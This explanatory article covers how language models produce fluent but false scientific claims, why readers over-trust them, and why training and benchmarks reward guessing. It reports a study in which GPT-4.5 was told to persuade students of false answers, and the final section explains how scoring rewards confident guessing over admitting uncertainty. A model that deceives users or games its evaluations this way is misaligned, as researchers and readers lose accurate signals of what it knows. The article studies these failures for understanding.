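# Fluent text and true statements: large language models in scientific work

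## What fluency and truth mean in scientific writing

A large language model (LLM) is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then train further to make it useful to people. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Scientists use them to draft papers, search the literature, analyse data and sometimes carry out whole projects. The models' output is nearly always fluent, meaning that it meets the norms of grammar, style and genre that readers expect of a scientific text, whatever its content. Truth is agreement between a statement and how things are, and a sentence can be fluent or true without being both.

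### How a model produces a sentence

Binz, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?*, define language models as statistical models of human language that predict the next token of a text. A token is a short string of characters. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word or a long number takes several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

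P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a language model is given an invented half-sentence from a drug trial, "After twelve weeks the drug had lowered systolic blood pressure by". It might give "10" a probability of 0.14, "8" a probability of 0.12, "9" a probability of 0.11, and "bicycle" a probability near zero. These probabilities depend on how similar sentences usually continue and on the earlier text. If the user has pasted in the trial's results, the right number becomes much more probable. If not, the model will usually produce a number anyway, and anything from about 5 to 15 would read well.

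The probabilities come from training. In the long first phase, called pretraining, developers run the model over a corpus, a collection of text that holds trillions of tokens for a modern model. At each position, the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and the formula has no term for whether the sentence is true. The penalty is about 0.1 for p = 0.9 and about 4.6 for p = 0.01.

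A model still learns a great deal of correct science this way. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, point out that the likely answer to a technical question will mostly match mainstream science, because mainstream science dominates technical text on the internet. Even with an error-free corpus, though, some false statements would remain probable for statistical reasons. After pretraining, developers train the model further on example dialogues, on people's ratings of its answers, and on tasks that a computer can mark, such as code that must pass tests. This makes the answers more useful and often more accurate, but it does not add a check on each statement. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of machines that automate research, notes that nothing inherent in an LLM limits it to true claims, or even to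 claims found in its source material.

Training on scientific language can make a model more fluent in scientific discourse without making every statement more reliable, as King concludes from the early failure of Galactica. Meta released this LLM in 2022 after training it on some 48 million scientific papers and other reference materials. It withdrew the public version after three days because users kept getting invented papers, some under the names of real researchers, and encyclopedia articles on the history of bears in space. Current models are far more accurate than Galactica was, but King's conclusion applies to LLMs in general.

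The completed invented sentence reads, "After twelve weeks the drug had lowered systolic blood pressure by 9 mmHg relative to placebo, and the difference was statistically significant." If this is true, changing 9 to 19 makes it false. Adding "not" before "statistically significant" also makes it false, in a way that would lead a doctor to leave the drug alone. All three versions have the same grammar and tone, and a copy-editor would pass any of them. In the made-up probabilities above, the most likely number was 10, and the correct one came third.

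Polished prose used to carry some information about the quality of the work behind it, though it was never proof. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 and flagged probable LLM help from the wording of the abstracts. For preprints from 2023 onwards, they compared the complexity of the writing (longer sentences, more syllables per word) with whether the work reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference. More complex writing went with better odds of publication among papers without signs of LLM help, but with worse odds among papers that had them. The team found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. Complexity is related to fluency but not identical to it, publication is only a rough measure of quality,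 and the data predate current models. Even so, the findings give editors a reason not to treat sophisticated prose as a mark of careful research in LLM-assisted papers.

### Faithfulness, and what "hallucination" means

Faithfulness is a third property, distinct from fluency and truth. A statement is faithful if it agrees with the source it supposedly comes from, so it can be faithful but false when the source is wrong. People often confuse faithfulness with truth because a faithful summary of a correct paper is also correct.

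Suppose that the blood-pressure monitors in the placebo group read 7 mmHg too high. The drug's real effect is 2 mmHg, nobody noticed, and the investigators published 9. An LLM that summarizes their paper could produce any of these sentences:

| Sentence in the summary | Fluent | Faithful to the paper | True |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The drug lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg. | yes | yes | no |
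| The drug lowered systolic pressure by 2 mmHg. | yes | no | yes |
| The drug raised systolic pressure by 9 mmHg. | yes | no | no |
| Drug systolic pressure by 9 mmHg is lower did. | no | yes, if one can parse it | no |

In the top row, comparing the summary with the paper won't reveal the error, because the error came from the monitors.

Philosophers disagree about what truth is, but scientific practice can manage with a modest idea described in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026). A claim is answerable to its target when a discrepancy between the two can affect whether people accept, correct or withdraw the claim. The trial paper is answerable to patients' blood pressure because a second trial could force a correction. A summary checked only against the paper is answerable to the paper.

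Faithfulness applies to data as well as to documents. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), LLMs were asked to select genes from a fixed table of statistical results. Some answers contained plausibly formatted gene identifiers that were not in the table.

The usual word for such output is "hallucination", but its meaning has changed over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to research on machine translation, where it meant translations unrelated to the original text. Researchers on summarization then applied it to any passage that the input document did not support, even a factually correct one. As models began to answer questions without a source document, the word came to include fluent but false statements. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds that the field still has no consensus definition. *HalluLens* (2025) argues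 for limiting the term to inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, and for calling errors about the world failures of factuality.

Liu and colleagues use Sherlock Holmes to show how researchers can disagree about what counts as a hallucination. A user gives a model a passage that puts Holmes at 221B Baker Street, asks where he lives, and gets the reply that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues propose that evaluators first specify a reference world, meaning whatever determines what is true for the task, and a rule for which source takes priority when sources conflict. An output then hallucinates if at least one claim in it is false by that standard. In the drug example, "9 mmHg" is true of the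 paper but not of the patients, so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on which of them is the reference world.

Merely marking a claim that nobody can evaluate as "unknown" is less acceptable in scientific writing, where a confident but unsupported claim is already a defect. A working definition of hallucination for science is therefore a plausible statement that a model makes confidently and that is false or has no source.

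### What a claim in a paper owes its readers

If a later review article repeats the claim "The drug lowers systolic pressure by 9 mmHg" and cites the trial, a careful reader can ask where the number comes from, whether it is correct, and who is responsible for it.

A claim is traceable if a reader can follow it back to the evidence it rests on. The cited work must exist, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) single out in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* as an unusually clear-cut matter. It must also report 9 mmHg for this drug, this comparison and this kind of patient. King warns that a system may retrieve a relevant paper and still misstate its conclusion or omit an important qualification. The trial paper should in turn lead to the dataset and the analysis that yields the number. King wants every factual statement in a machine-written paper to be traceable to an identified publication,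 a dataset, a recorded experiment, an analysis that others can run, or a formally verified deduction.

In the example, the whole trail is intact, but it ends at faulty monitors. Discovering the fault requires validation, which means testing whether a claim or result holds. Rerunning the analysis would catch an arithmetic error, but here it would give 9 again because the readings are wrong. Someone has to test the monitors or run another trial.

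Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must answer for a claim and bear the consequences if it is wrong. This responsibility falls on the authors. The trial's investigators must respond when a reader questions the monitors, and correct or retract the paper if the reader is right. The review's authors must answer for relying on that paper. Binz and colleagues describe a general consensus among scientists that an LLM cannot be a co-author, since nobody can hold it accountable for precision and integrity.

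The four groups of scientists in their article disagree about how much that matters. Eric Schulz and his co-authors liken an LLM to a knowledgeable research assistant. They argue that no new rules are needed, because assistants also make mistakes and authors are already responsible for their papers. Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West object that when a model writes the literature review, readers lose some assurance that the author knows the earlier work. An LLM, they say, produces a claim and then predicts which citation might go with it. Their description fits a model that writes from memory better than one that is given the papers. Schulz's argument holds only if authors actually do the checking that their responsibility implies.

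### How widely scientists use LLMs

Surveys show that AI use among researchers is common and growing, but their estimates vary. The publisher Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025. Its announcement, *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers*, reported that 84% used AI tools, up from 57% a year earlier, and that 62% used them for research and publication tasks. Over the same period, the share worried about inaccuracies and hallucinations rose from 51% to 64%. In a 2025 survey by Elsevier, another publisher, 58% had used AI tools for work, up from 37% the year before, according to *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* (Evans, 2026). HSE University in Moscow surveyed about 1,200 scientists and found that 85% used AI, according to Российская газета's *Около 85% ученых применяют искусственный интеллект в своей работе* (2026). "AI" in such surveys can include more than LLMs.

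Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, went to the papers instead. They took 1.19 million biomedical articles from 2017 to 2025 and tracked 379 style words, such as "delves" and "potential", that became markedly more frequent after ChatGPT appeared. Let q be the share of papers that contain at least one word from a chosen set, and p the share that the trend of 2018–2022 predicts for human writing. If a fraction β of papers had LLM help, and a share r of those contain such a word, then

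q = (1 − β)p + βr

Nobody can observe r, but it cannot exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − p)/(1 − p). For the single word "these" in abstracts from December 2025, q was 0.50 and p was 0.33, so β was at least 25%. Well-chosen sets of words raise this bound. For full papers, the estimate was 77% over 2025 and 89% in December of that year.

In passages of equal length from that December, the estimate was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods. Over the whole of 2025, it was 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for the rest, which suggests that much of the help is with the language. The method assumes that human vocabulary would have stayed on its old trend, but people may have picked up some of these words from the models. It also counts a paper with one retouched paragraph the same as one an LLM drafted entirely. The 89% is therefore an estimate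 of how many papers used an LLM at all, not of how many scientific claims originated in one.

Evans gives 61% for finding and summarizing new studies, 51% for literature reviews, and 38% each for analysing data and for drafting papers or reports. The companies that sell the models can see actual use. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 scientists, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) draws on about 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the sessions on Claude and 48.1% of those on its coding tool, Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). OpenAI sorted messages and Anthropic sorted sessions, so the difference between their results may have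 little to do with the scientists themselves.

LLMs now also do work that once seemed out of their reach. OpenAI's *Science* news page for November 2026 lists a physics result in which the model GPT-6 Astra helped turn an idea into a detailed proof. Research agents, which are LLMs that work in a loop with tools such as search, code or laboratory instruments, carry out whole projects. King describes agents that generate an idea, search the literature, write and run the code, analyse the results and write the report. One of them, The AI Scientist, already did all of this in 2024, with a simulated peer review at the end.

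Checking AI output takes up part of the time that AI saves. For *AI in Science*, a Google study, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom use some form of AI every day. The scientists reported saving almost seven hours a week, but also spending substantial time verifying what the AI produced. In OpenAI's study, about 45% of the scientists who answered a survey said that the time spent on verification limited ChatGPT's value, according to 许 (2026) in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese news report. The participants had all signed up for a free research plan, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues. Liao and colleagues found that these scientists asked the model for clarification, checking or revision after about one request in three. Some will have checked other answers outside the chat, against a paper or by rerunning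 an analysis, but the message logs don't record those checks.

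## Why readers trust well-written answers

Readers of a scientific text rarely have time to check every statement, so they also judge it by how it reads. Long before LLMs existed, psychologists were studying one such cue, processing fluency, which is the ease with which a person takes in information. The term describes the reader's experience, not the text. Fluent writing often produces processing fluency, but most people still find a fluent paper on particle physics hard to follow.

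### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" and asked whether each was true. Some statements appeared in red or blue, which stood out from the white screen, and others in less visible colours such as yellow or light blue. The students judged the less visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the highly visible ones significantly more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to take in, raises its perceived truth by about half a standard deviation.

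The usual explanation is that statements that are easy to read feel familiar. Familiar statements are more often true than unfamiliar ones, so the feeling is a reasonable guide most of the time. It misleads when the ease comes from something irrelevant, such as the colour of the type. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, identify confidence as another cue and cite a mock-trial study in which jurors found confident witnesses more credible and more expert. Collins and colleagues point out that in everyday life people take fluent language as a sign of technical expertise because they have few other reliable signs.

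### What models know and what people think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how people judge real LLM answers. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The team deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

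The participants never saw the model's own confidence, which the team read from its internal probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, the team used the probability the model gave to its chosen letter, relative to the other letters. For a trivia question, the team asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

Two measures compare these confidences with the facts. The expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct:

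ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |confₘ − accₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% are right, the gap for that group is 0.3. The error was much larger for the participants than for the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

The other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

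| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities therefore held a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, and very little of it reached the readers.

In a second experiment, the team varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest versions gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

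Readers did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. When the team simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the judgments where the two happened to agree, both gaps shrank. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not tell them which one is right.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound more confident than they should. The people who rate answers during training tend to prefer long, detailed ones, and once a model has produced an answer, the most probable explanation is one that supports it. The three models are now old, and newer ones deserve more trust because they are right more often, but that doesn't help readers spot the errors that remain.

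Explanations can help when readers are able to check the reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People recovered from 27.5% of the AI's errors when they saw only its answer, and from 47.5% when they also saw an LLM's explanation, so they still missed more than half. Their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5% with the explanation, above the AI's 60%. Much of the difference from Steyvers' results is probably because LSAT questions test reasoning about material on the page, while Steyvers' questions required outside knowledge. Many claims in a scientific paper are more like Steyvers' questions, since a reader can't tell from the text whether the blood-pressure monitors worked.

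### Epistemia

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) introduced the word "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when surface plausibility replaces verification. They asked six LLMs to rate 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable, and compared the ratings with those of NewsGuard, whose staff apply written criteria. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites, but two of them rated about a third of the reliable sites as unreliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 when given a site's homepage and 0.77 when given only its web address, probably because it had learned the outlets' reputations in training. Its ratings therefore cannot have depended much on the homepage, however well it justified them.

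The term "epistemia" has since acquired two meanings. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi calls it "a flaw in people's interpretation" of the models. With Capraro and Perc, he instead defines it as a structural condition, rather than a psychological quirk, in which plausible language substitutes for evaluation. Under that definition, it persists even when every answer is accurate, because the user receives a finished answer without weighing any evidence.

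The version about readers is testable, and Steyvers' results support it. The structural version is harder to assess because no error rate could count against it. It also assumes that LLMs have no internal monitor of uncertainty at all, which is difficult to reconcile with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan et al. (2026) defend a nearly opposite view, that a sufficiently powerful system trained on language learns a compressed model of the world, including much of its causal structure.

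Quattrociocchi and colleagues note that a search engine returned documents for the user to compare, whereas an LLM returns one synthesized answer, so the user can skip the comparison. People who look something up in a textbook skip it too, but a textbook has named authors who are responsible for its content.

### Arguments for either side

In *The sophist in the server*, Colangelo and Galli (2026) describe asking an LLM about a biological puzzle that had long troubled them. It gave a polished account of the mechanism and, when asked, argued the opposite just as readily and in an equally confident tone. They compare the model to the sophists of ancient Greece, who could attack or defend any thesis, and they worry that scientists will mistake a plausible-sounding argument for one supported by evidence. They say that an LLM explains why a signalling protein speeds up wound healing by recombining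 pathway descriptions and causal phrases from the literature, and that its explanation of why the protein does not can be just as coherent.

This is an anecdote about one puzzle, and arguing both sides is often useful. Colangelo and Galli themselves recommend asking models for incompatible hypotheses. A model's answer to an open question is some evidence, because the model chose it and models are often right. But if a scientist asks for the case for a particular hypothesis, a good argument is little evidence that the hypothesis is true, since the case against it might have read just as well.

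In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave psychology undergraduates questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. GPT-4.5 then tried to persuade each student of an assigned answer, and was allowed to say false things. In the last of five conversations, it always argued against the student's original choice, which was right for about half the students. It succeeded 76% of the time when arguing for the true answer and 82% when arguing for the false one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

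The rule for updating odds shows what this means for a reader:

odds after = odds before × P(persuaded | true) / P(persuaded | false)

The ratio here is 0.76/0.82, or about 0.93. A student who began at even odds and was persuaded had about a 48% chance of having the right answer afterward. The test was hard because the student had felt unsure about the last question, and because it involved instructions to mislead, which ordinary assistants don't have. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues did find an advantage for true answers when people were already very confident in their own.

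Feedback helped students learn which assistant to trust. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them in 95% of the final conversations, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them in 61%. Without feedback, people did not learn the difference. The assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. Scientists reading a paper mostly lack feedback too, since a replication may take years or never happen.

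### What is new about persuasive falsehoods

Colangelo and Galli concede that rhetoric has always shaped science, but they see its amplification and automation as new. People have always been able to write persuasive falsehoods, but defending a false hypothesis well took knowledge of the field and time to write, and it put the writer's reputation at risk. An LLM removes most of the work and has no reputation to lose. It may also be more persuasive than the average person. In another of Jones's experiments, people followed advice from LLMs 83% of the time and advice from other participants 65% of the time.

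In *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* (2026), the philosopher Ari Deller argues that the mere possibility that a persuasive argument is bad gives nobody a reason to distrust persuasive arguments in general. But if LLMs add enough bad arguments to the ones people draw on, Deller argues, persuasiveness stops being evidence of good reasons. Deller has in mind models that become extremely good at persuading people of anything. Models of ordinary skill could have a similar effect through volume, if bad arguments multiply faster than good ones.

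Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex prose now goes with lower odds of publication among LLM-assisted papers. The reversal held when they measured syllables per word, certain grammatical constructions or promotional language, and when they accounted for a preprint's month and field. LLM-assisted papers were also more complex on average in all three preprint archives they studied. Authors posted 36% to 60% more preprints, depending on the archive, after their first paper with signs of LLM help. None of this proves that LLMs caused the change. Authors may start using an LLM just when they have more to write, and the detector almost certainly misses text that people have edited heavily.

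Reber and Schwarz found that people were more likely to believe what was easier to read, but academic readers can also take difficult prose as a sign that the author knows the subject well. An LLM can write either way on request, giving a student a simple explanation or a referee a dense one. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), LLM judges scored test documents for expert-sounding prose, internal coherence and the plausibility of their empirical claims. Nearly every document scored close to the maximum on prose and coherence, so only the plausibility score could tell them apart. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer rely on the writing may fall back on an author's reputation or institution, which would cancel some of the benefit that LLMs bring to outsiders.

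### Whether experts are harder to mislead

Experts seem to resist wrong advice from AI better than novices do, but the evidence comes mostly from medicine and little of it concerns prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether fluent, confident language makes doctors more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Its clearest evidence is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were categories with no accompanying text, so fluent writing played no part. *Cognitive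 reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong AI output, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

Steyvers' participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at judging the model's answers on it. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of medication advice from physicians and a chatbot, both beginners and experts recognized at least 98% of the chatbot's answers as AI-written, but they could not tell from this which statements were correct.

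Expertise probably helps readers most by enabling them to check answers. The specialists in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) tested a question-answering system for scholarly papers by going back to the paper, for example to see whether the system had used the right sections. Work habits also matter. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which an LLM's responses contained planted errors. The participants who were least misled tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had verified a response. Those who were most misled kept returning to what the LLM had written.

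Outside their own specialty, scientists lose much of this advantage. A cell biologist can follow an LLM's account of a statistical method without being able to tell whether it is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) recreated that situation with high-school graduates, who could follow but not verify the explanations they were given for exam problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics. Comparable tests on working scientists are scarce. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) studied how members of the public judge AI output and left domain experts to future work. Expertise also doesn't help readers who don't check, and expert reviewers have passed papers with invented references that a simple search would have exposed.

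## Why error-free training data still yield false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a co-author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. False statements in the training text can cause such errors, but the errors can also occur without them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature* in April, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that a model pretrained on error-free text will still state falsehoods. They also argue that later training leaves many of these errors in place because developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing.

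### From writing to classifying

Writing only true statements should be at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, because a program that could do the first could also be used to do the second. Kalai and colleagues quantify this by turning any language model into a classifier that labels statements as valid or invalid. They show that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it classifies.

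A finite set of plausible texts, such as every sentence of the form "Person A was born on date B", can be divided into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, which contain |V| and |E| texts. The training data are error-free in the sense that they come from a probability distribution p that gives every text in E zero probability. Pretraining on a finite sample from p produces a model p̂, which also gives each text a probability. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E, which is the chance that a text it writes is false.

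The classification test is half valid texts and half errors. The valid ones come from p, and every error in E is equally likely to come up. The classifier labels a text x valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Theorem 1 then states:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. For birthdays it is about 1/364. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It equals |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts with p̂(x) above 1/|E|. This is the difference between how often texts in T come from the model and how often they come from the training sources.

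The proof has two cases, one for each way to mislabel a text. In the first, an error lies above the threshold. The test draws it with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. In the second, valid texts lie below the threshold. Let m be their total probability under p. They add m/2 to err_iiv, because valid texts make up half the test. The model must write texts below the threshold with probability at least m − δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this probability, since there are at most |V| of them and the model writes each with probability at most 1/|E|. The remaining probability, at least m − δ − |V|/|E|, belongs to errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

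Suppose the texts cover the 365 possible birthdays of each of 100 people, and the sources mention everyone equally often. A model has learned 80 of the birthdays and spreads its probability for the other 20 people evenly over the year. Each guess has a probability of 0.01/365, just under the threshold of 1/36,400, so the classifier labels them all errors. It mislabels the 20 true ones, which make up 10% of the test. The learned birthdays account for 80% of both the training text and the model's output, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.10 − 100/36,400, or 19.7%, and the model's actual rate is 19.9%.

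Another model might give the same 80 birthdays correctly and never mention the other 20 people. The theorem allows this error-free model because its δ would be 0.2. But pretraining discourages such a model, since the penalty −log p̂(x) is infinite for any new text about those 20 people. Kalai and colleagues show more generally that if δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of all the texts in T up or down would lower the average penalty, so training that keeps lowering the penalty should bring δ close to zero.

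Calibration usually means that confidence matches the rate of success. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on certain days, it should rain on about 30% of them. The δ in the theorem is a weaker test because it checks calibration at only one threshold. A useless model that gave every text the same probability would have δ = 0.

### Facts that appear only once

How large err_iiv is depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. Birthdays don't. Kalai and colleagues model such arbitrary facts as questions whose right answers are random and independent of one another, so that knowing one doesn't help with the next. "I don't know" also counts as a valid reply. Let N be the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

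err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question c has, which is 364 for birthdays. If sr is 0.20 and δ is zero, the bound is about 19% for a billion training examples, but only 8% for a million. Kalai and colleagues leave out the smaller terms when they conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of such facts wrong.

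A model may well memorize a fact that appears once in the training data. The errors come mainly from facts that never appear, and the singletons serve only to estimate how common those are, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If we remove one training example at random, there is a probability sr that it was the only example of its fact, in which case the remaining data lack that fact. The next example from the same sources has about the same chance of containing a fact that is absent from the training data.

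If a question never appeared with an answer in the training data, the model's probabilities cannot depend on the right answer. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) therefore treats those answers as random draws made after training. The classifier is then wrong about half the time on these questions, whatever labels it gives, so 2·err_iiv is at least roughly the share of unseen facts.

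Adding "I don't know" replies to the training text does not help much. A calibrated model reproduces their overall frequency, but pretraining does not tie them to gaps in the model's knowledge.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often facts recurred in the training data. They trained very simple models that predict each item from the one before it on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about those facts. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. In their tests on LLMs and simple models, worse calibration could mean fewer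 false statements, as the role of δ in the theorem suggests.

### Rare details, references and grammar

Scientific text is full of details that few other documents repeat, such as the number of mice in an old experiment, the melting point of a compound described in one thesis, or the page numbers of a little-cited paper. If the training data contain the full reference for such a paper in only one bibliography, they probably lack the references for many similar papers. A pretrained model asked about one of those missing references can still produce a plausible author, a real journal and a sensible year.

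However, Kalai and colleagues doubt that this explains most invented references. Authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, and other papers cite them, so most references should appear several times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest instead that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. Theorem 1 covers this case too, since it applies whatever the reason for a large err_iiv.

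Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, illustrate the effect of a poor model. They predicted each word from only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it cannot choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind". If the sentence is equally likely to begin with "He", the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Modern LLMs handle that sentence easily but have other weaknesses. For example, they process text as tokens instead of letters, which makes counting the letters in a word harder.

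Grammar is different because the same rules recur in almost every sentence. A model that has learned how subjects and verbs agree can apply the rule to new sentences, so err_iiv for grammar is close to zero and the theorem implies almost no errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the work, illustrates the difference with photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it determine a pet's birthday from a photograph.

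Many scientific facts are less regular than grammar but more predictable than birthdays. A chemist, for example, can roughly estimate a compound's melting point from those of similar compounds. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) that an earlier version of the theory treated all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Since almost all of them are false, a model could discover almost nothing under that assumption.

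An alternative proposal is to consider a "frontier" of candidate statements, each with a probability of being true between α and β. Among the frontier statements that a model produces, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the scientist gets on average one false statement for each discovery. In experiments on materials science and gene regulation, models made more discoveries when more of their training facts appeared only once. Preventing a model from going beyond its training data would remove these discoveries along with the errors. A scientist can use a false candidate as a hypothesis, as long as nobody presents it as a finding.

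### Why later training leaves the errors in place

Developers could remove many of these errors after pretraining by teaching models to decline to answer when they are unsure. This would raise δ, which is desirable here. Kalai and colleagues expect a well-trained assistant to be poorly calibrated in this sense.

The usual scoring discourages abstention. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even an answer with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives even slight credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench has an LLM grade each reply on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors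 earns 5 or 6.

Two OpenAI models show what this does to a ranking. The team gave them SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini ranks higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, even though it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told always to answer, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini therefore ranked lower in the original comparison only because it abstained.

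The people who rate answers during training may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and training passes that preference on to the model. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a matching pattern in four families of small open models. After preference training, the models' confidence in their multiple-choice answers had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to their accuracy, which had hardly changed.

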